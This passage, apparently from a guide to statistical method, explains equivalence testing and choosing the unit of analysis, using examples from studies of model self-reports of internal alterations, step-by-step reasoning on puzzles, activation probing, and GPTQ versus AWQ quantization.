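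Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put an upper bound of 0.15 percentage points on the models' advantage over guessing. An advantage that small is too little for any plausible method of supervising models by asking them about themselves, so the choice of equivalence margin hardly matters.

Ferrara also showed that the experiment could have found the ability if it existed. A model he had trained to report such alterations correctly identified all 100 real ones and all 100 shams, so the test could register accurate reports. A simple classifier reading the internal activations of two of the models without this training detected the alterations with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was there to report. An equivalence test needs this kind of check more than an ordinary test does, because an insensitive measure makes any two conditions look alike.

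The bound is tight partly because the models rarely changed their answers. With 11,216 pairs, a bound of 0.15 points is possible only if the reports after the real and sham alterations matched in roughly 99% of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration, and that confidence distinguished real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The equivalence result therefore applies to what the models said had happened and can't be extended to everything they reported.

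The bound also applies to the average over eight models. If each model contributed equally and seven had no ability, the eighth could have an advantage of about 1 point, which would still be too small to be useful.

### Testing the wrong unit

An equivalence test is easier to pass when the standard error is small, so a standard error that leaves out a major source of random variation can produce a false claim of equivalence. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that models lose track of long puzzles when they reason step by step, and that letting them use software tools works much better. In an appendix, they use an equivalence test with a margin of 5%, in which each observation is the average score of one of three runs. The runs repeated the same problems, so their averages differed only because of randomness on the servers that hosted the models.

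An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two conditions each have three runs on the same 200 problems, and the averages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A test on those averages has a 90% interval of about ±0.9 points and would easily meet a 5-point margin. But if the conditions give different results on 20% of the problems, the choice of problems alone gives a 90% interval of about ±5.2 points. An analysis that accounts for this variation could not show equivalence within 5 points, even if the two averages were identical.

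The test by Guo and colleagues therefore shows that a rerun on the same problems would probably give similar averages, but it gives little evidence about other problems of the same kind. A paired analysis would have been better, but they had not linked the results for each problem across the conditions.

Krishnamachari recommends that students average within each run by default, which works when every run draws a new workload. When the runs share the same problems, the averages can't be used to estimate how much results vary between problems, so the analysis has to use the problems as its units.

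*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) handles this better. It compares a simple and a more complex method of reading information from models' internal activations, using an equivalence margin of 0.03 on a correlation scale. It averages the difference between the methods over several random seeds for each of ten models, then runs the equivalence test on the ten averages. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise in each model's result without counting the seeds as extra models, so the conclusion can apply to models in general, as far as ten can represent them.

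Singh's compression experiment shows how an equivalence test can mislead when it uses the wrong unit. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model, and Singh repeated the process with five different samples. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, he tested each pair of compressed copies on all 14,042 MMLU questions. With one sample, AWQ was ahead by 0.3 points, and a 90% interval based only on the questions would run from about 0.9 points in its favour to 0.3 against, which would count as equivalence within 1 point. With another sample, AWQ was ahead by 2.9 points, and the same calculation would rule out any lead smaller than 2.3 points.

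As with training seeds, both intervals are valid for the particular copies tested, but neither reliably estimates the difference between the two methods. Treating the five samples as the units gives AWQ an average lead of 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from 2.9 points in its favour to 0.4 against. For this model, the methods therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, but not one with a margin of 2.
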